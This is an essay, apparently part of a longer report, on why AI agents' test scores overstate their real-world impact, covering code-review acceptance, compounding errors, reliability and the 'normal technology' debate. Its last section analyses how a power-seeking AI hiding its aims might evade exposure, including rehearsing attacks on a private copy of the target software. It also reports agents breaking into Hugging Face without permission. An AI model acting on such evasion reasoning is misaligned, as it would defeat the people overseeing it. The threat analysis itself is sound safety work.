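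Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, models' acceptance rates were 24 percentage points below their automatic scores. Some of the rejected code worked but was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Other changes broke something else or didn't fix the original problem. The jobs were also small, with human fixes averaging about 17 lines.

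The agents had only one attempt, while a human programmer would normally revise the code after a maintainer's comments. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems, and doesn't claim that the agents couldn't write acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the share of rejected changes may be much lower now. Acceptance rates rose more slowly than automatic scores, but the difference wasn't statistically significant among models that were the best available at the time.

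The study explains part of the puzzle, at least for 2025. A company that took a 60% score to mean 60% of its bugs would be fixed would have been disappointed, because someone had to repair or redo much of the work. Similar problems probably affect other tests. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs and noticed that agents struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to look for information. Tests with automatic grading tend to leave out such tasks.

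### Newcomers, staff and organisations

METR's time-horizon page compares its two-hour tasks with what a new employee or freelance contractor could do in two hours. On METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If the same ratio held for GPT-6 Astra, its horizon of about 40 hours would correspond to tasks that take an experienced employee two to eight hours. That is still impressive, but much less likely to make the employee unnecessary. The ratio comes from only a few tasks, so this is a rough estimate.

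Organisations also do a lot that their members' test scores don't measure. Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that someone can take responsibility for. He estimates that writing and debugging code is perhaps a third of the work, so instant coding alone would make a company only 1.5 times as fast.

The software company that nearly doubled its output did better than this, probably because it also let software do much of the reviewing. So a company can get past the limit, but only by reorganising. Comparing models with individual workers explains why gains have been smaller than scores suggest, but it doesn't mean they will stay small.

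### Long chains of steps

If a job has 50 steps and a single uncorrected mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish only 61% of such jobs:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

At 95% per step it will finish 8%. Both agents would look excellent in a test of single steps.

Noticing and repairing mistakes changes this a great deal. Let e be the chance of a mistake at each step, c the share of mistakes the agent repairs, and n the number of steps. Then

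chance of finishing = (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

| Success at each step | No repairs | Half of mistakes repaired | 90% of mistakes repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 78% | 95% |
| 95% | 8% | 28% | 78% |

An agent that repairs nine in ten of its mistakes is more likely to finish a task than one that makes a fifth as many and repairs none. But some mistakes can't be repaired. An agent can rewrite a bad line of code, but it can't unsend an email or restore a deleted database that had no backup.

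It isn't clear how well agents recover from mistakes in practice. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord took the good fit of his constant-risk model as a sign that they weren't very good at it. That model assumes the risk of failure stays the same throughout a task, so doubling the task's length squares the chance of success. An agent's 99% horizon, the length of task it can complete 99% of the time, is then about one seventieth of its 50% horizon. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord now thinks the risk falls during a task, which makes the 99% horizon even shorter relative to the 50% horizon. For an AI model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, constant risk gives a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes, while the curve Ord now slightly prefers gives about two minutes if the AI model is like earlier ones.

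Nobody knows which figure is closer. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Ord calls these horizons "deeply uncertain".

Results from repeated attempts at the same task suggest that much of agents' unreliability comes from particular tasks that they nearly always fail, which users can learn to avoid. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* cites an analysis of METR's data in which the 50% horizon for succeeding four times in a row was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than for succeeding once. It would be about eight times shorter for a model with GPT-5's success curve if all tasks of the same length were equally hard and each attempt were independent.

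However, companies need more than consistency. Narayanan's team also measured whether agents coped with small changes in their surroundings, could tell when they had failed, and failed in ways that were recoverable. Across models that three leading companies released over about two years, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only 5 or 10 percentage points. These results come from two benchmarks, and Narayanan presented them in July, before the autumn's models came out. They still offer one of the best explanations of the puzzle, because a company can use an unreliable agent to help its staff long before it can let the agent handle customers' money unsupervised.

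### What skill can't replace

A model that could diagnose patients perfectly still couldn't prescribe drugs where the law requires a doctor. It might also lack the patients' trust or access to the hospital's records. Narayanan adds that much professional knowledge is unwritten, so a model can't learn it until someone makes it available. He expects people to remove these barriers over decades. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity, partly because they had to reorganise production around electric motors.

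Even when AI does a task well, demand may grow enough to keep people employed. According to Narayanan, machine translation was close to human quality nearly a decade ago, but the number of human translators has remained fairly stable. Translators' work may still have changed, and machines may do much of it.

Driverless cars are the best-known example of a long gap between demonstration and wide use. In 1995 a car drove itself nearly all the way across the United States. According to an interview summary by TubeGraph, people concluded too early that full self-driving was imminent, and commercial services took about 30 years to arrive. In Summify's *Waymo Co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov*, a Waymo executive says a working demonstration is at most 1% of the work and making a reliable product takes about 15 years.

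One reason is how reliable a driverless car has to be. On a 2,800-mile journey, a car that drives itself 99% of the way needs a person for the other 28 miles. Human drivers typically go hundreds of thousands of miles between crashes serious enough for the police to record, so a car with no one at the wheel has to be thousands of times more reliable than the one in that demonstration. Good results also don't guarantee permission. Kapoor and colleagues note that people have resisted driverless cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers.

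AI should change most computer work faster than it changes driving. Spreadsheet errors are rarely fatal, a person can check the work before using it, and a company can install an AI model without buying new vehicles. Driverless cars are a closer comparison for work where mistakes are irreversible, such as surgery or large payments.

Some obstacles may remain however skilled AI becomes. Narayanan argues that no AI will predict the exact weather a year ahead, because tiny differences in the atmosphere grow too quickly, and that people are already close to similar limits in a surprising number of tasks. That may be true of some tasks, but it is easy to underestimate the room for improvement. For example, champion debaters might have seemed close to the limit of persuasion in typed conversation before AI beat them.

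Opponents are a different kind of obstacle because they can adapt. A company can fix the flaw an attacker is using, and a rival campaign can answer an argument. A model that does well on a fixed test may therefore do worse against people who learn from its success.

### How tests understate ability

Tests can also make models look weaker than they are. Evaluators often limit how many tokens a model can use, but in AISI's cyber ranges, models kept making progress as their token budgets grew. A weak scaffold can hide a skill, as it did in ARC-AGI-3. The leading companies also have unreleased models that outsiders usually can't test.

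Most tests score an agent working alone, but a company can run hundreds of copies. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of succeeding at each of 50 steps. If it works alone and doesn't fix its mistakes, it would finish the job about once in 70,000 attempts. Suppose instead that five copies try each step independently, and a reliable checker picks out a correct result if there is one. At least one copy would succeed at a given step 99.97% of the time, so the team would finish the whole job 98% of the time.

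Real copies share many blind spots, so their mistakes aren't independent. The checker also has to be right, which is much easier for a proof than for a business plan. But for work that a program can check, a large team of fairly unreliable agents could do far better than any one agent's score suggests.

If models are even better than their scores suggest, a lack of skill is less likely to be what is holding back automation. Part of the reason may be that most companies don't yet know how to build a good scaffold or check the work of a hundred agents.

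### The "normal technology" debate

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for a long lag. They argue that inventing AI methods, turning them into products, and getting people to use those products each happen at their own speed. They call AI "normal" but compare its importance to that of electricity and the internet. They expect its largest effects to take decades, with people remaining in control.

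*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published the same month, predicts a much shorter lag. In it, AI automates AI research in 2027 and becomes far better than people at every kind of thinking by about the end of that year. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, says self-improvement will probably begin within 2 to 10 years and make the pair's supposed limits on AI irrelevant.

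The AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology camps expected fairly similar things for 2026. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, says that in it AI makes AI software progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, and most of the dramatic events come later. In Asterisk's joint essay *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), both sides agreed that AI would spread through the economy fairly gradually until it could do virtually everything the best people can. Low unemployment in 2026 is therefore little evidence for either side.

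| Prediction | Who made it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI software progress 1.5 times as fast by early 2026 | *AI 2027* | Probably reached at Anthropic by autumn |
| Gradual effects on the economy before AI matches the best people | Both | Right so far |
| Most existing benchmarks could reach their limits by 2027 or 2028 | Both | Several already have |
| AI probably unable to discover new science independently by early 2029 | Both | Already wrong if mathematics counts |

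AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) calculated that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the predicted pace. *AI 2027*'s authors moved their forecasts later during 2025, and two of them moved theirs earlier again in early 2026, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast by October suggests that the predicted 1.5-fold speed-up arrived, though perhaps several months late.

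Company leaders were less accurate about timing. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026) notes that Elon Musk had expected chatbots to become smarter than people in 2025, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had expected AI to be writing 90% of all code by the end of that year. Neither happened, though AI was writing 90% of the code at Anthropic by September 2026.

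Narayanan's forecasts about the economy have held up better than his doubts about research. In July he said AI seemed nowhere close to the great moments of human invention that connect apparently unrelated fields, though he allowed for exceptions in narrow areas such as Erdős problems. The autumn's mathematical results weaken that claim but don't refute it, because it was Levent Alpöge who had the idea of combining the two techniques in the Riemann proof. By November, Kapoor and colleagues expected AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but saw a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked results and open-ended ones.

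Their theory doesn't require AI to remain weak, so rapid progress doesn't refute it. That also makes it hard to test, since we would expect two years of slow change whether the lag lasts decades or ends in 2028. The disagreement is about why automation is slow. A better model could remove the obstacle within months if the main problem is that agents are unreliable or don't understand a company's needs, but it would help much less if the causes are laws, contracts and the need to reorganise. Both explanations are partly right, but the results on reliability and code review suggest that the agents' shortcomings cause much of the delay. The lag may therefore end sooner than the history of electricity suggests, at least for work done on computers.

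### A system acting for itself

Slow adoption by companies is weak evidence that an AI seeking power for itself would fail, because it wouldn't have to wait for companies to buy it, retrain staff and rewrite contracts. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, acted without anyone's permission.

The premises would also matter in different ways. The system would need the skill itself, so a score that came from leaked answers would be just as misleading. But code that a maintainer would reject as untidy might be good enough for an attack, because it only has to work once and nobody has to maintain it. The right human comparison would be the organisations trying to stop the system, rather than a contractor working alone. These organisations have their own AI models and staff who know their networks.

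Reliability would probably matter more. Colleagues correct an employee's mistakes, but a system that was hiding its aims couldn't ask for help, and one visible mistake might end the attempt. If each of 50 steps had a 1% chance of exposing it, the system would stay hidden 61% of the time. Running ten independent copies of the operation would raise the chance that one succeeded, but cut the chance that all ten stayed hidden to less than 1%. A system could avoid much of this risk by practising in private, for example on its own copy of the software it planned to attack.

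Access, equipment and opponents would matter more to a system willing to break the law, and legal barriers would matter less, except where they restrict what banks and landlords will do for it. A new employee receives a computer, a password and a salary, while a system acting against its owners' wishes would have to get the equivalent from people who could take it back. Slow adoption offers some protection, because an agent without a company's passwords or payment accounts has less to misuse. That protection will shrink as companies trust agents with more of their work.
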